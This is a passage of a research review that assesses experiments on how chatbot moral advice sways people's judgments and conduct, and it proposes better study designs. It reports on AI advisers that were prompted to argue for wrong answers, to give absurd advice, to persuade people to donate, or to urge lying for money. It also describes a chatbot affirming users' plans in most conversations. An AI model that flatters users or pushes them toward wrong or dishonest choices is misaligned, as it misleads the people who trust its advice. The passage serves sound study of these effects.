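The first figure is calculated from the 8.4-point average shift for the top two groups combined, which also gave the earlier weight of 0.11. The difference between good reasons and none was not significant, and Landes and colleagues conclude that the reasons were no more persuasive than a bare recommendation. However, their statistics imply a 95% interval of about −1 to 7 points for the 3-point difference, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the recommendation. Participants who read good reasons did report rethinking their answers more than those who read none.

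Landes and colleagues did not predict the reversal after absurd reasons when they registered the study, and they advise caution in interpreting it. Participants were randomly assigned to the texts, so the 14-point gap between absurd reasons and no reasons is good evidence that terrible reasons weaken advice. Whether terrible reasons push people the other way is less certain, because no group answered twice without advice. If answers would have become 7 points more altruistic the second time without advice, the absurd advice had no effect and the bare recommendation had an effect of 14 points.

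Reasons can also change how people use advice without changing how often they follow it. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, written explanations did not significantly change how often participants used the AI's verdict. But 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% of those given one kind of explanation and 57% of those given the other. Some people apparently read the explanation instead of checking the evidence. A moral dilemma has no set of evidence to open, but an experimenter could record how long participants think or whether they ask for the other side of the argument.

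### Do people defer when advice seems good enough?

Landes and colleagues suggest that people check moral advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, move towards it because the chatbot recommended it. They compare this to glancing over code from a chatbot and deciding it looks good enough to try. This would explain why a recommendation without reasons works and why absurd reasons undermine it. It doesn't by itself explain why people would move away from the advice, because rejecting it should leave them where they started. Perhaps some participants took the ridiculous case for selling as a sign that there was no better one.

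The experiment doesn't rule out that people weighed reasons of their own. The "no reasons" text recommended that participants "sell the laptop for more money" and then repeated both prices, so participants could still see the main reason for selling. Similarly, in the footbridge dilemma, a recommendation to push the man brings to mind the five people this would save. If participants can easily supply the reasons themselves, printing them adds little, even for someone who thinks carefully about the advice.

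The texts also differed in whether they explicitly recommended selling. The version without reasons did so in its first sentence, while the version with good reasons only argued for it. One group may have responded to the recommendation and the other to the arguments, so similar shifts in the two groups could have had different causes.

Venerina and colleagues found that reasons did matter. Their 165 participants judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas, and on 12 of them a synthetic voice chose the answer that most people would reject. Participants agreed with the voice more when it added one or two sentences of justification, such as an appeal to the number of lives saved, and the difference was large (0.8 standard deviations). People would find it hardest to think of reasons for an unpopular answer, so the result fits the idea that reasons help when they aren't obvious.

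This evidence is weaker than it looks. Venerina and colleagues measured conformity as closeness to "predicted" responses derived from a control group, but the advice was meant to contradict that group. Readers have to assume that the predicted responses were the opposite of the control group's usual ones. A voice that gives reasons also speaks for longer and may seem more like a person, which could increase its influence however good or bad the reasons are.

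The reasons in all these experiments were short, and participants couldn't question them. In ordinary use, a chatbot can answer objections and find the consideration that matters to a particular user. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, conversations intended to shift moral judgments had large effects, from 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. The study had no condition in which the chatbot only stated its view, so the effects could have come from its arguments or its repeated insistence on one side.

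A better test of deference would vary the recommendation and the reason separately, using a reason that few people would think of. In the laptop case, the reason could be that the uncle might be embarrassed to learn later that his bargain had cost the seller $100. One group would read only a neutral restatement of the case, another would also read the recommendation, a third the reason, and a fourth both. If people defer, the recommendation alone should shift their judgments almost as much as the two together, but if they weigh reasons, the reason alone should produce most of the shift.

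Half of each group could also list the considerations on both sides before giving a first judgment. If a recommendation without reasons works by reminding people of the obvious ones, it should have less effect on those who have just written them down. If it changes their judgments as much as it changes other people's, they are more likely to be deferring to the advice.

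## Testing what an adviser's errors do

Deferring to a chatbot that is often wrong is risky, unless people rely on it less after it makes mistakes. On factual questions they do rely on it less, but mainly when someone tells them it was wrong. People rarely get that feedback on moral questions. In the closest experiment on moral advice, people who had just received absurd advice from a chatbot were still influenced by its next recommendation.

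### What counts as a moral error

Both recommendations in the laptop case are defensible, so a researcher can't use either as the adviser's mistake. But advice can contain mistakes that people on both sides of the dispute would recognise.

Advice can contain a wrong fact. For example, the adviser might recommend taking the $300 and claim that the uncle hasn't yet agreed to buy the laptop, when in the dilemma he has. Half the participants would read this version, and half would read an accurate one with the same recommendation. The fact has to matter to the decision, or the experiment will show only that people overlook details. The researcher could then correct the fact and ask for another judgment. People who had relied on the wrong fact should shift back, away from the advice.

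Advice can also include an irrelevant reason. For example, it might favour the online buyer because the buyer and seller share a birthday. The reason needn't be as absurd as the fortune-telling squirrels in Landes and colleagues' third experiment. A separate group should first rate how relevant the reason is, since participants may see a connection that the researcher doesn't.

An adviser can answer the same case differently when someone rewords it, as ChatGPT did with the trolley problem in early 2023. If it says once that a seller must keep a promise and once that the seller need not, at least one answer is wrong, and researchers can show this without establishing which one. If it only recommends a different option each time and both are permissible, its advice is arbitrary but not false. An experiment could give some participants two conflicting answers and others two consistent ones.

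Finally, advice can breach a norm that almost everyone accepts, for example by telling the seller to pretend that the laptop was stolen. A survey beforehand can confirm that nearly everyone condemns the advice. Such advice is the closest equivalent to a wrong answer on a factual question, but participants may conclude that the chatbot is malicious or broken rather than just mistaken.

Researchers can put any of these errors in the advice participants are about to use, to test whether they catch it. They can instead put the error in earlier advice, to test whether participants hold it against the adviser. All participants must then receive the same later advice, so that only the adviser's record differs.

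### Errors on factual questions

The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that seeing an algorithm make mistakes can make people less willing to rely on it. Participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less willing to stake their bonus on it than participants who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, give two reasons why moral advice may be different. People often make decisions without finding out whether the advice was right, and they find it harder to agree that moral advice was wrong than that a forecast was.

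Unlike the statistical model, which produced only numbers, a chatbot can argue for its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on the effect of this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for one group of participants, right half the time for another and always wrong for a third. The third experiment left out the half-right group. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed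 with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, another 128 students did not learn the correct answers, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

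The fifth question in these experiments was one the students were very unsure about, and when nearly everyone switches, there is little room for a difference to appear. In the third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues instead chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and randomly decided who would receive feedback. These are the shares who gave up their correct answer after a conversation:

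| | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance (p = 0.35). Given the size of the groups, a perfect record might have added about 10 percentage points to the adviser's influence without feedback, but probably not much more, compared with the 46 points it added with feedback.

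When the adviser disagreed with the students without feedback in the first four conversations, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But rejecting some of its errors didn't make them rely on it any less afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Someone who rejects a chatbot's view on one moral question might likewise trust it just as much on the next.

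The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers and gave feedback to all the participants making decisions. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. As in the 2015 experiments, errors reduced the AI's persuasiveness more than the humans', but an AI that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had never been wrong.

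Jones and colleagues doubt that their results will apply directly to politics and ethics, where people may hold strong views that are part of their identity. They also note that some interpersonal questions are never decisively resolved. A person taking moral advice is therefore usually in the same position as the students who never learned the correct answers.

### Absurd advice before a moral dilemma

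In their second experiment, with 490 participants, Landes and colleagues tested how an adviser's record affects the weight people give its moral advice. After judging the laptop or the used-car dilemma, participants asked a chatbot two questions of their own and read its advice on an unrelated dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give advice that "looks useful but is actually not useful at all". When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the chatbot recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

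After the first two exchanges, participants rated the quality of the useful chatbot's advice at 38.0 and the absurd one's at −33.4, on a scale from −50 to 50. They then read either altruistic or egoistic advice on their original dilemma and judged the dilemma again. The altruistic and egoistic advice was the same for both chatbots.

| Earlier advice | Change after altruistic advice | Change after egoistic advice | Gap |
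|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 | 23.8 |
| Absurd | +11.5 | −17.6 | 29.1 |

The gap in each row is the effect of the final advice. If participants had discounted advice from the absurd chatbot, the gap in the bottom row would be smaller. As with the label effect, the test compares the two gaps. It tests for a three-way interaction because three factors are involved, namely the chatbot's record, the direction of the advice and the time of the judgment (before or after the advice).

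The gap was 5.3 points wider after absurd advice than after useful advice, whereas discounting would have narrowed it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.30), and its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +15. A record of absurd advice could therefore have reduced the advice's effect by about 5 points out of 24, or a fifth, but probably not by more. This result is more informative than the nonsignificant label effects described earlier, because it makes a large loss of influence unlikely.

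The study doesn't show why the chatbot's record made so little difference. Landes and colleagues conclude that participants responded to the final advice itself and not to their opinion of the chatbot. But participants could have been weighing the reasons in the advice, or deferring to it because that particular text looked sensible.

Participants may also have stopped thinking of the chatbot as a bad adviser. After they read the final advice, their average rating of the absurd chatbot rose from −33.4 to 0.6, compared with 30.5 for the useful one. They believed they were helping to test an experimental system, so they might have expected its quality to vary. Ordinary advice may also have looked better after absurd advice, such as a recommendation to buy potted plants. But the participants who had seen absurd advice still said they were less willing to follow the chatbot.

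In Landes and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's earlier advice was useless but not immoral. Someone might reasonably think that a chatbot's views on interpretive dance are little guide to its judgment on promises. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments saw the adviser fail on the same kind of question that they discussed last, so its record was more relevant. To find out whether moral errors reduce the influence of later moral advice, researchers would need to repeat Landes and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot that had earlier recommended something nearly everyone condemns.

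### Advice modelled on criminals

Researchers can also give people a reason to expect errors without showing them any. For their 2022 paper, Krügel and colleagues ran three experiments with a final sample of 1,593 US participants in total. Each participant played a recruiter filling a job, a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, or a health official filling a place on a kidney waiting list, and had to choose between a friend and a stranger. The recruiter, for example, thought the stranger was better qualified but felt an obligation to the friend. An adviser said, without giving reasons, that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or unacceptable. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they would decide for the stranger.

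In the first experiment, the adviser was either an impartial person or an algorithm that imitated the decisions of impartial people. In the second, the adviser was an algorithm, and participants read that nobody knew what its advice was based on. In the third, the adviser was either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals. The effect of the advice is the difference in answers between people who read "unacceptable" and people who read "acceptable".

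| Adviser | Effect of the advice, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 16.0 | 9 to 23 |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial people | 12.8 | 6 to 20 |
| Unexplained algorithm | 11.0 | 4 to 18 |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 | −6 to 9 |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 17.5 | 11 to 24 |

Participants largely ignored advice from the criminal but not from the algorithm that imitated criminals. The difference between the two effects was about 16 points and highly significant. People can therefore take the source of moral advice into account, but they treated a suspect source differently when a machine imitated it. The advice contained no reasons, so they had little besides its source to judge it by.

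But the comparison isn't fully randomised. In the third experiment, Krügel and colleagues tested the two groups advised by an algorithm before the two advised by a human, and the human-advised groups contained more men. Adjusting for sex, age and several attitudes reduced the difference only slightly, to 14 points, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that participants wanted relief from a difficult choice, so they assumed the unexplained algorithm was sound. But advice from a convict would have offered the same relief, and participants didn't take it. Perhaps an algorithm modelled on many convicts seemed less likely to share the faults of any one of them. A panel of convicts would be a better human comparison than a single convict. A conviction is also an imperfect sign of bad advice because, as the researchers acknowledge, people who do wrong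 often know what would have been right.

### Errors in real chatbots

The errors in these experiments were deliberate, and some were obvious. Real chatbots make errors that users would find much harder to see.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's responses to moral dilemmas with those of four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first study, with 285 US participants, the models recommended inaction more often than people did. The second, with 474 participants, found this bias again and found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. The third, with 491 participants, found both biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

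404 Media gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One wording asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call instead of helping, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Suppose a model answers "no" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 60% of the time. It then recommends helping in 10% of its answers to the first wording and 60% of its answers to the second. The 50-point difference comes entirely from the wording. The average of 35% might reflect a bias towards inaction, or staying on the call might be the better choice, so the researchers needed a comparison with people.

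The biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) describes a fourth study, in which the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases. Neither the version without that training nor one trained on data from psychology experiments showed them. Maier told Dolan that the team hadn't tested whether the biased advice influences users.

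In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how far models' verdicts depend on wording. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a separate model rewrite each one while preserving the moral conflict. Four models released between September 2024 and April 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The models could also decline to judge.

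Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. The researchers treat this as noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on about 8% of the dilemmas when asked three times without any edits. But asking only twice would produce inconsistent verdicts less often, perhaps 3–6% of the time, so the edits may have had a small effect. Changing the point of view altered far more verdicts, 27% when the story was retold in the third person and 21% when it was retold in the first person without the forum's vocabulary.

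Other rewordings added a remark by the narrator. In one dilemma, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine had questioned her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models originally said no one was at fault. When the rewritten version ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was wrong, three of the four blamed him. A changed verdict is not always an error, though. In other versions, the narrator admitted to having behaved this way before, which is relevant evidence.

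Across all the rewordings, 12.4% of verdicts changed, but only 58% of those changes, or about 7% of all verdicts, altered whether the narrator was to blame. Verdicts changed most often when a model had first said that no one was at fault (54%) and least often when it had blamed the other party (9%). The advice is therefore least stable on dilemmas with no clear culprit, which may be the ones people most want help with.

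The models' verdicts also depended on the form of the request. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts. Giving the models only the story, without instructions to judge it, changed 55%, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. That format is closer to how people normally use a chatbot, but its figures are less certain because another model had to infer a verdict from each reply. Models that reason at length before answering changed 19% of their verdicts when the form of the request changed.

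Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' answers. Newer models have replaced all those named here, so the size of these effects may have changed.

### Feedback that could reveal inconsistency

A person who asks whether to leave the call sees only one answer, and "no" looks like reasonable advice. To see that something is wrong, they would need the answer to a question they didn't ask. Two roommates could describe the same quarrel to the same chatbot, receive incompatible verdicts and never compare them. People can't reliably detect the problem from the tone of the advice either. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, the third-person versions changed the most verdicts but produced slightly more confident explanations.

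Users can check for inconsistency by asking again with the opposite wording or by telling the story from the other person's side. This works better in a new conversation, because the chatbot's first answer may influence its second. If the answers conflict, the first verdict depended on the wording, but even answers that agree could share the same bias.

Asking a different chatbot has a similar limit. The four models in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study agreed with one another on about 71% of verdicts, so a second opinion would often reveal a disagreement. But if most chatbots lean towards inaction, their agreement that someone should do nothing is weak evidence that they should.

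Other errors need different checks. Calling the uncle can reveal a factual error in the advice, and a friend would probably object if the advice were to lie about a theft. It is harder to learn from what happens after the decision. If the uncle is angry about the sale, the seller learns how he feels, but not whether the extra $100 justified breaking the promise.

Developers are better placed to find inconsistency, because they can test a model on thousands of dilemmas, each worded in opposite ways, and publish how often its advice changes. A chatbot could also run both wordings before replying and tell the user when the answers conflict.

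No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a warning would make people rely less on moral advice. To test this, an experiment could have participants judge the laptop dilemma and then read a chatbot's answers to two wordings of another case. Half of them would see conflicting answers and a note pointing out the conflict. Everyone would then read the same altruistic or egoistic advice on the laptop dilemma and judge the dilemma again. To detect a halving of the advice's effect, these two groups would need about as many people as the two percentage groups in the proposed experiment on stated confidence. A third group could read the conflicting answers without the note, to show whether people notice the contradiction themselves.

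## Checking whether advice changes conduct and lasts

In nearly all the moral experiments described so far, following the advice had no real consequences for participants. In the laptop case, for example, no one had to give up $100 to keep the promise or explain the sale to an uncle after breaking it. Participants were also judging what another person should do, and people don't always do what they think they should. Researchers can test whether advice changes conduct by putting real money at stake, and whether its effect lasts by questioning participants again weeks or months later. They can also make the advice more realistic by using live conversation or an adviser participants already know.

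Asking people whether they followed the advice is easier but tells us less. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of participants who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks later, and the figure was 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. Some of these people would probably have done the same without the advice.

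Opinions are also an uncertain guide to actions. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 UK adults talked to a chatbot that either urged them to sign a real petition or discussed something neutral. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions was only weakly related to how many signatures it won, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. One of those eight, which concentrated on facts about the issue, was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures.

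With so few versions, the true correlations could still be moderate (the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8). Even so, slider responses give a researcher little basis for saying which of two kinds of moral advice would change conduct more.

### Advice to lie for money

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) used a task in which participants could earn more by lying. The 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of 1 was worth £0.50 and a report of 6 was worth £3, and the researchers paid one participant in ten, chosen at random. Honest reports should average 3.5. A higher group average shows that some people lied, but not which ones.

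Most participants first read a short text that urged them to be honest or to lie. People had written some of the texts. GPT-J, an open language model much weaker than today's chatbots, had generated the others after training on the human ones. Half of these participants knew which kind of author had written their text, and the rest knew only that the two were equally likely. These are the average reports when participants didn't know the source:

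| Advice | AI text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Urging dishonesty | 4.59 | 4.58 |
| Urging honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |

People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98. The AI's advice to lie raised that average by 0.61 and increased the share of people reporting a six from 21% to 32%. Its advice to be honest had no detectable effect. The pattern was the same for human advice.

Leib and colleagues conclude that advice can corrupt people but doesn't make them more honest. The second claim is less secure, because honest advice could change the average less. If the advice to lie meant "report a six", it moved the average 30% of the way from 3.98 to 6. Complete honesty would have lowered the average by only 0.48, so honest advice with the same proportional effect would have lowered it by 0.14. The 95% interval for the effect of the AI's honest advice runs from a fall of 0.28 to a rise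 of 0.31, which includes a fall of that size.

Telling participants that an algorithm had written the advice to lie made almost no difference to what they reported. Their average report was 4.61, compared with 4.59 when they didn't know. This is consistent with the weak effect of source labels on moral judgments, though the interval is wide enough that disclosure could have removed up to 40% of the advice's effect. The comparison avoids one weakness of many label experiments, because people had actually written the human advice. Participants who had to guess the source were right 49.9% of the time, so the writing style didn't reveal it.

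Money doesn't necessarily make people less responsive to advice. Here participants could profit by following the advice to lie, and Leib and colleagues suggest that they used it as a justification. People advised to give money away have no such incentive to follow the advice.

### Donations after advice and after persuasion

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked roughly 420 people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The instructions to both kinds of adviser explained the decision without favouring giving or keeping the money.

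On 7-point scales, participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.64 compared with 4.35) and its advice as more convincing (5.01 compared with 3.45). Yet the amounts they gave did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. Maier and colleagues cite a similar result from *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), where the source of advice affected how responsible people seemed for a selfish choice but not how much others would pay to punish it. They also cite a counterexample by Babin and Chauhan, who found that human advice made people more generous in economic games than AI advice did.

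In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points.

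| | Maier and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's task | Advise on the decision | Persuade people to donate |
| Human comparison | Another participant | Professional canvasser |
| Money at stake | £97, if they won a lottery | £1 |
| People knew they were talking to an AI | Yes | No |
| Number of people deciding | About 420 | 2,888 |
| Effect of the AI on donations | −5% of the prize (not significant) | +21% of the bonus |

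The smaller sample can't explain the gap, because Maier and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about £8, and 21% of £97 is over £20. But they could have missed an effect as small as the canvassers', which would be about £6.

The stakes may explain part of the difference, since giving away a pound is easier than giving away most of £97. But people can also be generous with a prize they don't expect to win, and those without advice already offered 31% of it. Disclosure probably explains less, because source labels have mattered little elsewhere. The charities, the models and the length of the conversations also differed.

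The most likely explanation is that one AI was trying to raise donations and the other wasn't. When asked directly how to split the £97, ChatGPT-5.5 gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. But in conversation, it adapted to the person it was advising. It named an amount in 64% of chats, averaging £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers.

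The advice suggested £36.70 on average, only £6.30 more than people gave without advice, so it could hardly have changed the group's average donation. If everyone who heard an amount had adopted it, and the others had ignored the conversation, the average would have risen by about £4. If those who heard an amount had instead given it the typical weight of 0.39 from Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average would have risen by £1.60, far too little for this experiment to detect. The result therefore shows that neutral advice didn't make people as a group more or less generous, but individuals may still have responded to it, some by giving more and others by giving less. Participants' first preferences and final decisions correlated at about 0.83, though, so most people probably didn't change their amounts much.

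A direct test would keep the £97 decision and randomly assign participants to versions of the same AI instructed to argue for giving more, argue for keeping more, or advise without taking a side. If persuasion explains the gap, the first two groups should give very different amounts.

The AI's lead over human persuaders may also depend on how much it writes. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, on policy opinions, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to roughly the length and speed of expert debaters, its lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The difference between AI and human persuaders is also small in written appeals, which involve no conversation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals by language models received an average of 52.7% of participants' donations, and human appeals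 received the rest.

### Three months with a robot or human adviser

Participants in these experiments had never met their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a person who did the same job, gathering intelligence and analysing threats.

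The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill 4 million. After choosing, they read a recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths and chose again. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

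| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Moved after the first recommendation | 20 of 41 | 10 of 21 |
| Of those, moved again after the second | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

Of the 30 cadets who initially changed their positions, 16 eventually returned to their original ones. Among all 62 cadets, about a third finished more protective of civilians than when they started, and only one finished less protective.

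After the second recommendation, 34 cadets changed their answer, all towards protecting civilians. Random changes would have gone in both directions, so the sample is large enough to show that the cadets responded to advice. But it is too small to show that the robot and the person were equally influential. The share of cadets who moved after the first recommendation differed by 1 percentage point between the two advisers, with a 95% interval of about 26 points either way. The researchers had decided to treat the advisers as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.75 points on the five-point scale, which is a generous margin when the median answer moved by 1 point.

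The cadets all received the recommendations in the same order, so they may have followed whichever advice came last, or they may have found the case for protecting civilians more convincing. Some mentioned that soldiers had signed up to fight, which supports the second explanation. The study also can't show what the three months contributed, because no group received the advice from a stranger. The cadets made all three choices after the three months, so the study measures the effect of advice from a familiar adviser but not how long it lasts.

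### A chatbot with a moral outlook

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* includes a follow-up test. The study used two versions of GPT-4o, one deontological and one utilitarian, and the researchers checked that each answered in line with its principles. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a chatbot, for an average of about two and a half exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone. The analysis included 124 of the 160 people who started.

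In ten of the dilemmas, causing harm would do a lot of good. In the other ten, a similar harm would do much less. Comparing the two sets yields separate scores for concern about consequences and rejection of harm, using a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013:

utilitarian score (U) = share of harms rejected when they do little good − share rejected when they do much good

deontological score (D) = share rejected when they do much good ÷ (1 − U)

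Someone who rejects 9 of the 10 less beneficial harms and 6 of the 10 more beneficial ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 0.86. From a single yes/no dilemma, a researcher couldn't tell whether a person had become more concerned about consequences or less troubled by causing harm.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own outlook. The best measure of the effect is the gap between the two randomly assigned groups, here in units of roughly one standard deviation:

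| Gap in favour of the matching chatbot | Before | Right after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Utilitarian score | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

After adjusting for small initial differences, about 57% of the deontological gap and 83% of the utilitarian gap remained. The researchers take this as a sign that participants had internalised the principles. But the follow-up reused the dilemmas that participants had discussed, so some may have remembered their answers or the chatbot's arguments. Testing participants on new dilemmas would show whether their outlook had changed more generally.

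A second experiment tested whether the effect extended to real political issues. In it, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone. They then read 11 proposed new local policies and rated how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. The proposals covered abortion, compulsory vaccination, quarantine, organ donation, assisted dying, torture of terrorists, the death penalty, gun ownership, military service, surveillance and prostitution.

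The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less favourable to the policies. Multiplying these two relationships gives an estimated indirect fall in support of 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. The fall was significant for voting intentions on all 11 policies and for agreement with all but the death penalty. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on support for any policy.

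These estimates are weaker evidence than the shifts in the scores. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not participants' deontological scores, so the link between scores and policy views could reflect another difference between participants. The estimates also cover only one route from chatbot to policy view, and the total effect could be smaller or larger. The fall in support applied both to allowing abortion and to banning most private gun ownership, so it doesn't look like a shift to the political left or right. The researchers attribute it to a reluctance to approve changes that might violate a moral value. To test this, an experimenter could describe half of the policies as existing laws and ask whether to abolish them. Participants rated the policies in the same session as the conversations, and nobody observed how they voted, so the experiment doesn't show a lasting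 political effect.

### Effects after several months

Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer before contacting participants from all their persuasion experiments again, in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their policy opinions, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. Neither the AI's nor the canvassers' appeals had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

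Keeping 15% of an effect after most of a year is compatible with keeping 57% or 83% after two weeks. But the topics and the amount of discussion differed, so the figures can't be combined into a single rate of decay. How long an effect lasts matters more for decisions people make repeatedly, such as whether to keep giving to a charity, than for one-time decisions. If a chatbot persuades someone to sell the laptop to the online buyer, the uncle has lost his bargain even if the seller changes their mind a week later.

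### What each check costs

Leib and colleagues saved over £3,000 in bonuses by paying only one participant in ten, but this also cut the expected reward for a lie to a tenth. Private reports let people lie without embarrassment, but researchers then can't tell whose conduct the advice changed. Donations are visible, so researchers can measure how much each person's giving changes, but people may give more because someone is watching.

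Answers given as amounts of money also vary more than a researcher might expect. Donations in the £97 experiment had a standard deviation of about £24, so detecting an effect of £5 with 80% power would take roughly 360 people per group. That would fall to about 110 if everyone stated a first preference and the analysis adjusted for it. Maier and colleagues asked only the advised groups for a first preference, so they couldn't make this adjustment when comparing them with people who got no advice.

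A live conversation with a chatbot is more realistic than a fixed text, but the experimenter loses control of the advice. ChatGPT-5.5's accommodating suggestions show how much this matters. One compromise is to assign the recommendation at random, let the chatbot argue for it freely, and check in the transcripts whether it did. This tests directed advice, which may influence people more than the advice they get when they ask a chatbot an open question.

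**Longer contact.** The cadet study, which involved three months of joint work, had only 62 participants. Detecting a 20-point difference between a robot and a human adviser, such as one swaying 50% of people and the other 30%, would take about 95 people per adviser. Testing whether familiarity matters would take an equal number of people who had just met their adviser.

Some people drop out before follow-up, and those who return may differ from those who don't. More than a fifth of the participants did not complete the three sessions with the morally programmed chatbots, even though the sessions spanned only three weeks. The effect that remains at follow-up is also smaller than the immediate one, so a study just large enough to detect the immediate effect will probably miss it. Using new dilemmas at follow-up avoids the problem of participants remembering the earlier ones but adds variation,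 so the sample must be even larger.

Researchers could combine most of these checks by turning the laptop case into a real decision. Two participants would agree to trade a token for £2, and another buyer would then offer the seller £3. A chatbot would recommend either keeping or breaking the agreement, chosen at random, and the seller would decide. A month later, the seller would face a similar choice with a new partner and no advice. The sums would be small, but the researchers would be encouraging some people to break a promise to a real person. They would have to compensate the disappointed buyers and tell the sellers afterwards that the advice had been chosen at random.

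## Judging whether reliance on moral advice is calibrated

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed someone's decision about a promise and that the change lasted, but this doesn't establish whether the person should have followed the advice. Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with how much weight the advice deserves. On factual questions, researchers can work out how much weight that is.

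### With an answer key

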